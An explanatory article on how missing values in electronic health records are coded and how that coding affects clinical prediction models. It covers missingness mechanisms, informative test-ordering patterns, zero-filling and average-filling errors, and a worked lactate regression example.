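# How the coding of missing data shapes clinical machine-learning models

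## What an absent value in a clinical record can mean

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of some outcome, such as a heart attack within ten years, from data that a health service already holds. The data come from the electronic health record (EHR), which doctors, nurses and laboratories fill in as they work, and which is full of gaps. Most formulas cannot calculate with a gap, so before a model is trained, somebody fills every gap, or has software fill it, with a zero, a category called "unknown" or a flag for "no information". The missing-data coding is the rule for what to enter, and the model uses whatever is entered as a fact about the patient.

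A general practice wants to estimate a 58-year-old woman's risk of cardiovascular disease, but the cholesterol field in her record is blank. Her doctor may have seen no need for the test, or may have ordered it without anyone drawing the blood. The laboratory may have measured her cholesterol, but the result never reached the record. Another hospital may hold the result, or she may have refused the test. The blank looks the same in all five cases, but it should suggest different things about her heart. Groenwold (2020), in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*, explains that a doctor who doesn't order the test has probably judged the patient's risk to be low, so the blank is a good sign, possibly a better one than a low reading. The blank doesn't suggest low risk if the result is at another hospital, where she may be seeing a cardiologist.

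Her record also shows nothing under hospital admissions in the past year. Hospital systems store each admission as an event, and she had none, so the true value is zero. Coding the blank as 0 loses no information, provided that the practice would have heard of an admission elsewhere.

The mix of reasons for missing values in a real practice is seldom known, because hardly anybody asks. Keuken, Brouwer and colleagues (2011), in *Diabetes care*, studied 1,485 patients recorded as having type 2 diabetes at four Amsterdam health centres. Of these, 356 had no HbA1c result (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) for 2007, and 19 general practitioners gave the main reason for each gap. Half of the 356 were under a specialist, whose record system did not feed into the practice's own. Another 8% had not turned up at the laboratory, the practice had failed to invite 6%, and 7% had been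 tested outside the calendar year. A further 7% did not have type 2 diabetes and had been given the wrong diagnosis in the record. The same blank can therefore mean that a patient's diabetes needs a specialist or that the patient does not have the disease. The percentages come from one district and one way of organising care, but the reasons are probably similarly mixed elsewhere.

*A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Overmars, Niemantsverdriet and colleagues, 2022) draws on laboratory experience at a Dutch university hospital to list what a missing test tends to suggest. A doctor may skip CRP, a marker of inflammation, because the patient has no fever, and the value would most likely have been normal. A doctor may also skip an antibody test because visible shingles make the diagnosis obvious, in which case the value would most likely have been abnormal. Some gaps come from automatic rules. If the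 laboratory measures the thyroid hormone free T4 only when another thyroid test is out of range, and that other test is normal, the missing free T4 would probably have been normal too. A haemoglobin result without the haematocrit that always accompanies it may mean that a measurement failed. The reasons for ordering or skipping a test usually go unrecorded, since doctors are rarely asked to state the clinical question on blood test forms.

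Sometimes the information exists but is missing from the record. *Missing Clinical Information in NHS hospital outpatient clinics* reports that clinicians lacked key information for 15% of 1,161 patients, and that in over half of those cases the doctor relied on the patient to supply it.

### From the record to a row of predictors

Most prediction models work from a table with one row per patient and one column per predictor. A simple model for the woman above might be

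risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × age + c × cholesterol)))

where training picks the numbers a, b and c that best fit what happened to past patients. Without a cholesterol value the sum in the brackets has no answer. More elaborate algorithms replace the sum with something harder to write down, but they start from the same kind of row.

Someone has to build the rows of data a model uses from health records, and an absent value can acquire its code at any stage of that process. The first stage is the source system, where staff and machines enter data. Overmars and colleagues describe results too low for the analyser to measure, which the laboratory reports as "less than" some limit. The less-than sign may be stored as text, separately from the numbers. When a laboratory renames a test, new results go into a new column and the old column receives no more.

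Extraction, the copying of data out of the source system, creates more gaps. In *A distributed analysis approach for pharmacovigilance data from electronic medical records*, Kesselmeier, Thalheim and colleagues (2026) pooled nearly 800,000 stays at ten German university hospitals. Some wards were not connected to the server that supplied the project's data. Some records were not linked to a particular stay, and the project dropped those it could not match by date. About a third of stays had no medication data, and the share with such data ranged from 10% at one hospital to 100% at another. A patient with no drug listed may have taken none or may have been on an unconnected ward.

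Aggregating many entries into one number can also create missing values. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, predicted catheter infections in Leuven using predictors such as the highest temperature at each daily prediction point and the last blood pH since the previous one. If nobody measured pH that day, the cell is empty, even if there is a value from the day before. Beaulieu-Jones, Lavage and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and managing missing structured data in electronic health records*, took the median of each patient's outpatient results for each test, after discarding everything more than five years from the middle of the patient's record. A different time window would leave different values missing. Rules for diagnoses matter just as much. In the German project, a disease with no entry, such as diabetes,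 counted as "not documented" if the stay had at least one other diagnosis, and as missing if the stay had none.

People who talk about handling missing data usually mean encoding, in which an analyst writes 0, −1, an average or "unknown" into the cells that are still empty. If the analyst leaves them empty, the training software's default serves as the encoding. The software may delete the row or, in some methods that use decision trees, treat "missing" as its own category and send those patients down one branch.

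### Standard codes for absence

Much of this confusion is avoidable in principle. HL7, the organisation behind the main standards for exchanging health data, publishes a list of codes for the reasons a value may be absent. The list, *DataAbsentReason*, is part of HL7's current exchange format, FHIR, and had 15 codes as of November 2026. Under their definitions, the cholesterol field would be coded roughly as follows.

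| What happened | Closest FHIR code |
|---|---|
| The doctor saw no need for the test | not-performed |
| The doctor ordered it, but nobody drew blood | not-performed |
| The result never reached the record | unknown |
| Another hospital holds the result | unknown |
| The patient refused | not-performed, or at a stretch asked-declined |
| No proper value exists | not-applicable |

Even a conscientious sender would thus record a test the doctor judged unnecessary in the same way as one that someone failed to carry out, and the difference between the two is perhaps the one that matters most to a prediction model. HL7's older *NullFlavor* list also separates "unknown", "not asked" and "not applicable", but its default is "no information", which gives no reason for the absence.

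In practice, few senders record why a value is missing. Kesselmeier and colleagues found that the German hospitals hardly ever filled in the FHIR reason. Some HL7 rules also allow or require senders to omit the element without explanation. Under HL7 Europe's *Handling Missing Data*, a sender leaves out an optional element whether the data do not exist, are confidential or are not pertinent. Under HL7's *MCC eCare Plan Implementation Guide*, for exchanging care plans, a sender that does not know why data are missing must leave out the element. HL7's *FHIR 30678*, a change request for the American core rules, recommends the code "unknown" for hidden data to protect privacy, because the code "masked" might itself reveal too much.

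OHDSI, an international network that converts health records into a common format for research, maps every such code to one number. Under OHDSI's *Standardized Vocabularies*, a patient's refusal, a missing value and an untranslated term all become concept ID 0. The draft of a new edition describes this merger as intentional and advises researchers against using codes for absence. The policy is defensible for a database of clinical facts, but a modeller who uses only the standard fields cannot tell the reasons apart, even if the hospital recorded them. The common format has a separate field for the original code, so the reason may still be there if the hospital supplied that code.

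### Notation and the three mechanisms

Let X be a predictor with gaps, such as cholesterol, and let Z be the predictors that every patient has, such as age and sex. The missing indicator M equals 1 when X is absent and 0 when it is present. Y is the outcome, 1 if it occurs and 0 if not. X has a value even when M = 1: the woman has a cholesterol level, whether or not anybody knows it. (Papers differ here. Many write R for the indicator, and R = 1 means "missing" in Groenwold's article but "observed" in some others.)

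The missingness mechanism is the process that determines which values are absent. Statisticians classify these mechanisms using a scheme Donald Rubin introduced in 1976, and Gao and colleagues give a hospital example of each type.

Values are missing completely at random when the chance that a value is missing is the same for every patient: P(M = 1 | X, Z) = P(M = 1). This can happen, for example, when equipment breaks down and that morning's patients go without a measurement.

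Values are missing at random when the chance of a gap depends only on recorded data. Formally, P(M = 1 | X, Z) = P(M = 1 | Z), where M = 1 means the value is missing, X is the value itself and Z is the recorded data. Despite the name, such gaps can be systematic. For example, staff may score consciousness on the Glasgow Coma Scale more often in intensive care than on other wards. Intensive-care patients differ from the rest, but the scores are still missing at random if the record shows which ward each patient was on and, among patients on the same ward, the chance of a gap does not depend on the score.

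Values are missing not at random when, even after accounting for Z, the chance of a gap depends on X itself or on something unrecorded that is associated with X. Patients in severe pain decline to rate their pain, so the highest scores go missing. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues give an opposite example: doctors test for rheumatoid factor, an antibody, mostly in people who show signs of rheumatoid arthritis, so high values are the most likely to be recorded. They also point out that including another variable can change the type of missingness. If the record contained the signs that prompted the test, and these fully explained the doctors' choices, the same values would be missing at random.

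No analysis of the recorded data can distinguish values missing "at random" from values missing "not at random", because both can produce the same table. Suppose 100 patients share the same age and sex, and their cholesterol results are high for 30, normal for 30 and blank for 40. If 20 of the missing values are actually high and 20 are normal, then 20 of the 50 patients with high cholesterol and 20 of the 50 with normal cholesterol lack a result, so the values are missing at random. If all 40 are normal, then 40 of the 70 patients with normal cholesterol lack a result but none of those with high cholesterol do, so the values are missing not at random.

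"Completely at random" is easier to refute than "at random". Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues took 143 laboratory tests in about 600,000 American patients and trained an algorithm to predict, from a patient's other tests, whether a given result would be present. It did noticeably better than guessing for all but 38 of the tests. For 28 common tests, the predictions were good enough that the team treated the gaps as largely at random, but they acknowledged that proving this would require some of the unobserved values. Good predictions show that recorded data explain much of the absence, but they don't rule out that the missing value itself also affects whether it is recorded. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, class "at random" among the assumptions that are critical and untestable.

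### Informative missingness

A prediction model has a more practical use for M. Missingness is informative when Y depends on M given the observed data, that is, when patients who are alike in Z have a different risk according to whether X is blank:

P(Y = 1 | Z, M = 1) ≠ P(Y = 1 | Z, M = 0)

Informative missingness is a link between whether a value is missing (M) and the outcome (Y), whereas "not at random" describes a link between M and the value itself (X). Either can exist without the other, but writers often conflate them. Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, say that informative presence, their term for data whose presence or absence reflects a patient's health, implies a process that is not at random. That is true in their example, where a patient's blood pressure goes unmeasured because it is normal, but not in every case.

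A missing test result can help predict death even when the chance that it is missing does not depend on its value. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients of the same age, 200 are frail. Frailty is not in the record, and it is equally common among people with high and normal cholesterol. Doctors skip the cholesterol test for the frail patients and order it for everyone else. Within a year, 30% of the frail patients and 5% of the others die, whatever their cholesterol. The result is missing for 20% of patients at every cholesterol level, so the data do not count as "missing not at random". But patients without a result have a 30% risk of death, compared with 5% for those with one.

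When patients are in too much pain to rate it, their pain scores are not missing at random, because whether a score is missing depends on the score itself. These gaps would still be uninformative for a model predicting catheter infections if infections affected 3% of patients regardless of pain, since patients with and without a score would have the same risk. The same gaps would be highly informative for a model predicting the need for strong painkillers.

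Training data contain Z, M and Y for every patient, so anyone can check whether missingness is informative in them, but not whether values are missing "not at random". Doctors' decisions to order tests often predict what happens to patients. The check does not show why this link exists or whether it will hold at another hospital or next year.

### Discrimination and calibration

Whether a given code helps or harms a model depends on how one scores the model, and two scores recur throughout the literature.

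Discrimination is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. Suppose a model gives five patients risks of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and the outcome occurs in the patients at 40% and 20%. Pairing each patient who had the outcome with each who did not gives six pairs. The patient with the outcome has the higher predicted risk in five of them; the exception pairs 20% with 30%. The share of correctly ordered pairs, 5/6 or 0.83, is the c-statistic, which for a yes-or-no outcome equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The c-statistic is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

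Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and actual rates. If a model gives 100 patients a risk of 20% each, about 20 of them should have the outcome. If only 10 do, the predicted risks are twice as high as they should be. Doubling every risk predicted by a well-calibrated model would ruin its calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. The error would be serious for a doctor who starts treatment above a fixed risk.

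Missing data can make a model's predicted risks wrong without changing how well it ranks patients. Groenwold simulated 20,000 patients, about a third of whom had the outcome, and removed half the values of the only predictor, mostly from patients at low risk. He trained a model on these data, with zeros in place of the missing values and an indicator marking them as missing, then applied it to 20,000 new patients with complete data. Its c-statistic was 0.663, the same as that of a model trained on complete data, because with one predictor and no missing values both models ranked the patients in the same order. But its predicted risks were on average about ten percentage points too high, because it had learned the relation between measured values and risk from patients selected for measurement, who tended to be at higher risk.

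## What missing tests reveal about patients and their doctors

Groenwold programmed his simulation so that patients at high risk had their predictor measured more often. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, looked for such links in real hospitals. They studied 669,452 patients, nearly everyone who visited two large Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006. Except for HIV tests, they included every laboratory test that had a numeric result and that at least 1,000 of these patients had that year, which came to 272 tests. The outcome was whether the hospitals' records listed the patient as alive in July 2009.

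The team first looked only at whether a test was on record, not at its result. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having the test was associated with higher or lower survival for 233 of the 272 tests. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die, and blood gases showed some of the strongest links. The link was weaker for the white blood cell count. Of the 227,505 patients who had one, 92.9% survived, compared with 95.0% of the whole group, which implies about 96% of those who had none. Tested patients were older, but even after the adjustment their odds of death were 1.45 times those of untested patients, so a missing count (M = 1) was associated with better survival.

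A second experiment compared how well a test's results and the timing of the doctor's orders predicted survival. For each patient and test, the team drew one order at random and looked up the previous one. One model used the two results and any "high" or "low" flags from the laboratory. Another used the hour and weekday of each order and the time between them. Both models also used age, sex and race. Enough patients had repeat tests to make this comparison for 210 kinds of test. For 36 of these, neither results nor timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race alone. For 118 of the other 174, timing predicted survival better than results did.

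White cell counts show how far timing can outweigh a result that ought to be reassuring.

| White cell count | Three-year survival |
|---|---|
| Normal, ordered at 4 am | 85.4% |
| Low, ordered at 4 pm | 93.0% |
| High, ordered at 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the last count | 78.9% |
| Low, at least a year after the last count | 97.4% |
| High, at least a year after the last count | 95.3% |

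Doctors generally see patients in the middle of the night only when the patients are sick, and they rarely repeat a blood count within a day unless something worries them.

This finding has limits. For 127 of the 210 tests, the best model used both timing and results, so the results still helped with prediction. The models were also deliberately simple. Each used a single laboratory test, and the patients ranged from people at a routine check-up to people in intensive care, so the hour of an order partly indicated whether the patient was in hospital. Adjusting for the clinical setting explained some, but not all, of the link between hour and survival. A model that already had the patient's ward, diagnoses and drugs would presumably gain less from timing. Still, timing also predicted readmission within 30 days better than results did for 56 of 70 tests.

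### From illness to a recorded value

Nobody thinks that a blood test at 4 am kills people. The order and the death have a common cause, and the path from one to the other runs roughly like this:

sickness → concern → test order → recorded value

A patient on a ward gets worse, and a nurse or doctor becomes concerned after noticing the colour of her skin or the way she breathes. That concern leads to a blood test, and the result enters the record, so M, the indicator for a missing result, is 0. The sickness also raises her risk of dying, so M predicts death even though it has no effect on it.

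Suppose 100 of 1,000 ward patients are deteriorating, and 30% of these die, compared with 1% of the rest. Doctors order a lactate test for 70 of the 100 and for 90 of the other 900. About 22 of the 160 tested patients die (14%), and about 17 of the 840 untested ones (2%). A model trained on which patients were tested, without the lactate values, can still learn that untested patients have about a seventh of the tested patients' risk of death.

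In an emergency department, a missing lactate result can instead signal a higher risk of death. Suppose staff draw blood from everyone on arrival except patients so ill that they go straight to the operating theatre. Of 1,000 arrivals, 40 go to theatre without the test and 16 of them die. Of the 960 with a result, 29 die. The risk of death is therefore 40% without a result and 3% with one. If an analyst pools data from the two departments and gives the model an indicator for missing lactate but no information about where the patient was, the model will learn an average effect that is wrong for both departments.

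The Boston data show this reversal for 22 tests, with tested patients surviving more often than untested ones. These tests included cholesterol and prostate-specific antigen, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. Cholesterol is a low priority for gravely ill patients, and people who never come for a check-up may differ from those who do in many other ways. In the general practice described in the previous section, by contrast, a missing cholesterol result was a good sign.

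Ordering a test can affect a patient's outcome if it leads to treatment. Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016), in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, describe a pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death than others because their doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that relied on the model to relax their treatment would have put them in danger. Test orders can be misleading in the same way when they regularly lead to effective care.

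### Patient, clinician and hospital routine

Several quite different things can lie behind a missing indicator.

Missing tests can reveal something about the patient's state. *Imputation of missing values for electronic health record laboratory data*, a 2021 study of stroke and heart-failure patients in two large health systems, found that gaps in all the common laboratory variables were related to how much other disease a patient had.

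A test order also reveals the clinician's judgement, which can add information that no laboratory value contains. Agniel and colleagues point out that an order at 4 am reflects the doctor's experience, intuition and physical examination of the patient, little of which enters the record in a form that a model can use. Two patients may have identical results even though an experienced doctor was worried about only one of them.

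The third is routine. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) separates orders that a clinician chose to make from those that every patient of a certain kind receives. If a ward takes blood from every patient at dawn, the presence of a result shows that the patient was on the ward, not how ill she was. Whether a routine test was done can still predict outcomes, because wards treat different kinds of patients, but the prediction then depends on the hospital's testing schedule.

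Tests went missing for several reasons during the pandemic. Tan, Getzen and colleagues (2023), in *Informative missingness*, examined laboratory gaps in 69,939 hospital patients with a positive COVID-19 test, at 15 sites in three countries, between January 2020 and September 2021. They compared the gaps across sites, demographic groups and time, and looked for tests that tended to be missing together. Changes in the gaps over time looked useful for identifying severe cases, as one would expect if doctors test more as a patient gets worse. Tests that went missing together reflected clinicians' ordering habits. The patterns were also related to the hospitals' capacity to treat patients, so a missing result could depend on how stretched the hospital was as well as on the patient. At seven of the 15 sites, the analysis also exposed errors in matching the hospital's own test names to the project's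 common list, and a model trained on such data could treat the resulting gaps as clinical signs.

Whether a test is missing can depend on the patient's state, the clinician's judgement and the ward's routine, and these are hard to separate afterwards. Comparing patients on the same ward at the same hour removes some of the effect of routine. It does little to separate the patient's state from the clinician's judgement, because the judgement is mostly a response to the state. The distinction still matters because a new ordering policy can remove the routine part of the signal overnight, even though patients are as ill as before.

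### Neural networks trained on the gaps

Machine-learning researchers began studying this signal seriously around 2016. Lipton and colleagues trained models to recognise 128 diagnoses using data from 10,401 stays in the children's intensive care unit of a Los Angeles hospital. The data consisted of 13 measurements, such as heart rate, blood pH and urine output, arranged hour by hour. Their main model was a recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. When they replaced missing values with zeros, its AUROC averaged 0.813 across the diagnoses. Adding an indicator for each missing value raised the average to 0.825. With only the indicators and no measurements, the network still reached 0.783.

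The indicators contained a lot of information, but the network could get most of it from the measurements too (and perhaps from the conspicuous zeros). For a few diagnoses, the indicators gave better predictions than the measurements. For children on dialysis with end-stage kidney disease, the AUROC was 0.90 from indicators alone and 0.85 from measurements alone. But the test set held only a tenth of the stays, perhaps 25 of them with that diagnosis, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

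Logistic regression gained almost nothing from hourly indicators, with an average AUROC of 0.724 without them and 0.727 with them. The model can only add a fixed amount to the score whenever a given value is missing, while a recurrent network can use context. In the paper's example, a missing heart rate may mean that one patient went for a walk and that another had an emergency.

Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, built the age of each measurement into the network itself. Their model, GRU-D, fills a gap with a mixture of the patient's last reading and the average over all patients:

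filled value = γ × last reading + (1 − γ) × average

The weight γ lies between 0 and 1 and stays level or falls as the last reading gets older. If a patient's last heart rate was 120, the average is 90 and γ has dropped to 0.5, the network uses 105. Training sets how fast γ falls for each variable, so the network can learn how long an old reading stays useful. In one intensive-care dataset, γ hardly changed for most variables but fell steeply for a few, including temperature, breathing rate and the pH of arterial blood. The network also receives a flag for whether each value is present, and its memory fades in a similar way.

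On two public sets of intensive-care records, GRU-D predicted outcomes better than networks that filled gaps with averages or last readings. Che and colleagues also compared how often each variable was missing with whether the patient died. The strongest links, some positive and some negative, were mostly for variables that were seldom missing. This makes sense because when staff skip a measurement they almost always take, it suggests that something unusual has happened.

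Later results are more mixed. In *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data*, Ehrig, Bullock and colleagues (2025) simulated yearly visits by older adults at risk of falls. Indicators neither improved nor worsened the AUROC, even when the simulated risk of a fall depended on which values were missing. Each dataset had only 250 patients, and whether a value was missing depended on the patient's recorded traits or on the value itself, not on a doctor's concern about the patient. The result is a reason not to assume that indicators always help, but it is weak evidence about intensive care.

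### Telling doctors what they already suspect

A doctor who orders a troponin test suspects a heart attack. If a model has learned that patients with a troponin order are at higher risk, and raises an alarm because of the order, the alarm and its risk score reflect what the doctor already suspected.

In 2021, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tried to measure how well a model can predict patients' outcomes from the care that staff order and give. They trained neural networks on 42.9 million American hospital stays, using demographic and admission details and the first day's billing charges. The charges listed what staff had ordered and done, down to single tablets, but included no test results or vital signs. The AUROC for death in hospital was 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that had the full records of patients at two hospitals. For a long stay it was 0.82, compared with 0.86,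 and for readmission it was 0.71, compared with 0.77.

For deaths, the charge model ranked 11% of patient pairs wrongly, more than twice the full-record model's 5%, so calling the results close, as the paper does, is generous. The comparison is also rough, because the patients differed and the charge model often had much less than 24 hours of data. The true gap could be larger or smaller. Similar accuracy also does not prove that the full-record model relied on clinicians' actions, since two models can reach the same score from different information. The study does establish that a respectable AUROC is not evidence that a model has detected anything the staff had missed.

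A more direct check is to score a model only on the predictions it makes before clinicians act. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) did this for the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's AUROC was 0.62 when the study counted all predictions up to the point where patients met the criteria for sepsis, including some made after clinicians had recognised the illness. Without those late predictions it was 0.47, no better than guessing. Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that the team suspected some of the model's data encoded clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. The drop fits that explanation but does not show which data were responsible, and treatments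 could reveal that suspicion as easily as tests.

Such a model can also do harm. Suppose a doctor suspects a dangerous condition, orders a test for it and rules the condition out when the result is normal. The model may still report a high risk because it has learned that ordering the test is associated with bad outcomes. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues worry that the doctor will then order more tests to find out why.

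A prediction based on one clinician's suspicion can still be useful to another. Doctors already go through a chart to see which tests their colleagues ordered and infer what they were thinking, as Lipton and colleagues note, and a model can extract similar information for someone with no time to read the chart. The case for passing on nurses' suspicions is even stronger. Nurses watch patients continuously and write down their worries, but other staff rarely look at these notes, according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (2026) explains that nurses can also find it hard to justify a worry when the vital signs have not changed. A warning system called CONCERN therefore estimates risk from signs of closer watching in how nurses document their patients, and shows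 the result to the whole team. Passing on a nurse's worry is useful only if somebody acts on it, so the developers were right to plan a cluster-randomised trial with deaths, length of stay and cardiac arrests among the outcomes.

Hospital managers can also use these predictions. They need to know how many very sick patients they have tonight, and for staffing it doesn't matter whether the doctors knew first. But this doesn't help a patient nobody has worried about yet. Her tests are missing because no one ordered them, and a model that associates missing tests with good health will rate her risk as low.

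## Zeros and other numbers standing in for missing measurements

In a model that Chen and colleagues trained to predict deaths from pneumonia, a heart rate of 0 lowered a patient's predicted risk more than any other value, including ordinary heart rates. In this dataset, 91% of patients had no heart rate on record, and whoever prepared the data had entered 0 for each of them, a practice called zero-filling. The model used these zeros like any other heart rate.

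The team could see the fault because they had chosen a type of model that people can inspect. An explainable boosting machine adds up one curve for each predictor,

log-odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(heart rate) + …

and an analyst can plot every curve. The heart-rate curve was high for very slow hearts (10 to 30 beats a minute) and for very fast ones (above 125), as a doctor would expect. Between 38 and 125 it ran flat at +0.22, and at 0 it stood at −0.04. The difference, 0.26 on the log-odds scale, multiplies the odds of death by about 1.3. If a patient has a 10% risk while her heart rate stands at 0, her risk rises to 12.6% when a nurse types in her actual rate of 75.

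Nobody in the data had a recorded heart rate between 38 and 125. Clinicians tend to write down abnormal findings, so Chen and colleagues concluded that the patients recorded as 0 were the ones whose heart rates had been normal. The low risk at 0 was therefore about right for those patients. The +0.22 wasn't based on any patients, because the software had filled the gap by carrying the curve straight across from one dangerous extreme to the other.

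Other algorithms would probably do much the same. A decision tree sorts patients by cut-offs, such as "heart rate below 80". Any cut-off between 38 and 125 divides the training patients in the same way, and many programs choose the midpoint, here about 81. The tree then groups a new patient with a rate of 75 with those who have very slow heart rates, and one with a rate of 90 with those who have very fast ones. Once the tree has also separated the zeros from the slow heart rates, it groups neither new patient with the zeros. Random forests and boosted trees have the same problem because they combine many such trees. A neural network fits a smooth function by reducing its errors on the training patients, and there are none between 38 and 125 to lower the risk it predicts there. Chen and colleagues allow one possible exception, a Bayesian model that starts with a strong assumption of low risk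 and keeps it where data are lacking. They didn't train these other models, but their argument depends on little beyond the lack of training patients between 38 and 125.

Analysts usually test a model on patients held back from training, but this does not expose the fault. In the pneumonia data, the held-back patients have no heart rates between 38 and 125 either, so the test cannot reveal errors in that range. Earlier users of the dataset had not noticed the fault. The predictions would stay correct in practice as long as staff left out normal heart rates and software filled in zeros. They would go wrong in a hospital where a monitor records every patient's pulse.

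The best repair would be to collect the missing heart rates, but this is rarely possible years later. Chen and colleagues instead edited the curve by hand, lowering the risk for rates from 38 to 125 to about the level the model had learned at 0. This avoided retraining the model, though they expected much the same result from filling the gaps with random rates from that range and retraining. The edit depends on their explanation of why the rates were missing. If some patients died before anyone took a pulse, the level at 0 combines the risks of very different patients. The edited curve also assigns the same risk to rates of 70 and 120, although 120 is fast for an adult at rest. The data can't correct this, so a better curve would have to come from a doctor's knowledge.

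### Filling gaps with the average

Chen and colleagues found a case where filling gaps with the average of the recorded values did more harm than using an impossible zero, although the average looks more sensible. The P/F ratio compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen in the air she breathes, and a low ratio means that her lungs are working badly. In a set of intensive-care records, 60% of patients had no P/F ratio. Clinicians have little reason to measure it if colour returns quickly to a patient's fingertip after a pinch, so the missing ratios belonged mostly to patients with good lungs. All the gaps were filled with 323.6, the average for the measured patients.

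The model's curve was mostly as expected, with high risk at low ratios and low risk near 1,000, but at about 323 the risk dropped sharply and then rose again. All the patients without a measurement had been assigned that value, and because most of them were doing well, the model learned to associate it with low risk. A patient with a measured ratio of 323 had impaired lungs and a raised risk, as the curve on either side indicated, but the model gave her the low risk of people who had never needed the test.

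Editing the curve cannot fix this. In the heart-rate model, the zeros and the range with no data were in different places, so the team could edit the curve in that range without affecting the zeros. With the P/F ratio, healthy and ill patients sit at the same point on the curve, and any height that suits one group is wrong for the other. Chen and colleagues recommend filling the gaps with a number that no patient can have, such as −1, which can be safer than a plausible value because it keeps the two groups apart. The problem was again hard to detect from overall accuracy, because the prediction at 323 was right for the 60% of patients who had no measurement.

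More elaborate imputation methods, which replace an absent value with an estimate, also handled this ratio poorly. The team tried MissForest, which predicts each missing value from the patient's other data using many decision trees, and a method that averages the values of the most similar patients. Both put the missing ratios well below 1,000, although the doctors' behaviour suggested that most were near 1,000. This is to be expected, because such methods learn from patients who had the measurement, and those patients were sicker. The estimates spread healthy patients over a wide range of low ratios, which lowered the predicted risk for the truly ill patients in that range. Chen and colleagues judged that this could be worse than filling with the average, since it affected patients with ratios anywhere from 0 to 800 and left no conspicuous dip for a program or a person to find. Nobody knows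 the true missing ratios, so their judgement relies on a believable explanation of why doctors skipped the measurement, which may not hold in other intensive-care units.

### How a fill changes the risk of a measured patient

An invented example shows how a number entered in one patient's record changes the prediction for another. Of 1,000 patients, 600 have no lactate test, and 5% of them die. Another 200 have a lactate of 2, and 10% die. The last 200 have a lactate of 4, and 30% die. That makes 30 + 20 + 60 = 110 deaths, or 11% overall.

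An analyst fits a straight line, risk = a + b × lactate, by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors. The slope b is the covariance of lactate and death divided by the variance of lactate. The calculation below uses zeros for the missing values.

- Average lactate: (600 × 0 + 200 × 2 + 200 × 4) / 1,000 = 1.2
- Variance: (600 × 0² + 200 × 2² + 200 × 4²) / 1,000 − 1.2² = 4.0 − 1.44 = 2.56
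- Covariance: (30 × 0 + 20 × 2 + 60 × 4) / 1,000 − 1.2 × 0.11 = 0.28 − 0.132 = 0.148
- Slope: 0.148 / 2.56 = 0.0578
- Intercept: 0.11 − 0.0578 × 1.2 = 0.0406

A patient with a lactate of 2 gets a predicted risk of 0.0406 + 2 × 0.0578 = 0.156, or 15.6%. Her actual risk is 10%, and her own record is complete and correct.

The results below come from repeating the same steps with other fill values. Filling in 1 amounts to assuming that untested patients have a normal lactate, and 3 is the average of the measured values. The last fill, 99, is a sentinel code, a number that means "missing" but is stored in the column like a real value.

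| Number in the gaps | Average lactate | Variance | Covariance | Slope | Risk with no test | Risk at lactate 2 | Risk at lactate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 2.56 | 0.148 | 0.0578 | 4.1% | 15.6% | 27.2% |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.36 | 0.112 | 0.0824 | 4.4% | 12.6% | 29.1% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.1000 | 11.0% | 1.0% | 21.0% |
| 99 | 60.6 | 2,212 | −3.416 | −0.0015 | 5.1% | 20.0% | 19.7% |
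| Actual risk | | | | | 5% | 10% | 30% |

When missing lactate values are filled with zero, risk rises by 2.5 percentage points per unit of lactate between 0 and 2, and by 10 points per unit between 2 and 4. A straight line fitted to the three groups can't match both slopes, and it overestimates the risk in the middle group. Filling with 1 instead brings the two slopes closer together, so the error shrinks.

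Filling in missing values with the average does the most harm to patients with a lactate of 2. A line fitted to tested patients alone would correctly predict risks from 10% to 30%. Adding 600 low-risk untested patients at the average lactate leaves the slope unchanged but lowers the whole line by nine percentage points, because the average risk falls from 20% among tested patients to 11% among all patients. The line then predicts a 1% risk for a patient with a lactate of 2, which is lower than the risk for patients whose doctors saw no need for a test.

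When missing lactate values are coded as 99, the line has to fit both the real values and a point far from them, so it reflects almost nothing except whether a patient had the test. Every tested patient gets a predicted risk of about 20%, the average for the tested group. The slope is slightly negative, so the predicted risk is a little lower at a lactate of 4 than at a lactate of 2.

Adding the missing indicator M removes the error. The model becomes

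risk = a + b × lactate + d × M

and it has three numbers to fit three groups. In every case a is −10% and b is 10 percentage points per unit, so a lactate of 2 gives −10 + 20 = 10%. Only d depends on the fill. It is +15 points for a fill of 0, +5 for a fill of 1 and −15 for a fill of 3, and each time the untested patients come out at 5%. The tested patients now determine the line, and the fill has no influence on them.

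The usual scores would not reveal the error in the zero-filled line. It ranks the three groups in the correct order, so its AUROC is 0.72, the same as with the indicator. Its average prediction is 11%, which matches the overall death rate. But 200 patients have predicted risks more than 1.5 times what they should be, and a hospital that acted on every risk above 15% would treat all of them. Filling with 3 does lower the AUROC, to 0.66, because it puts the patients with a lactate of 2 below the untested ones.

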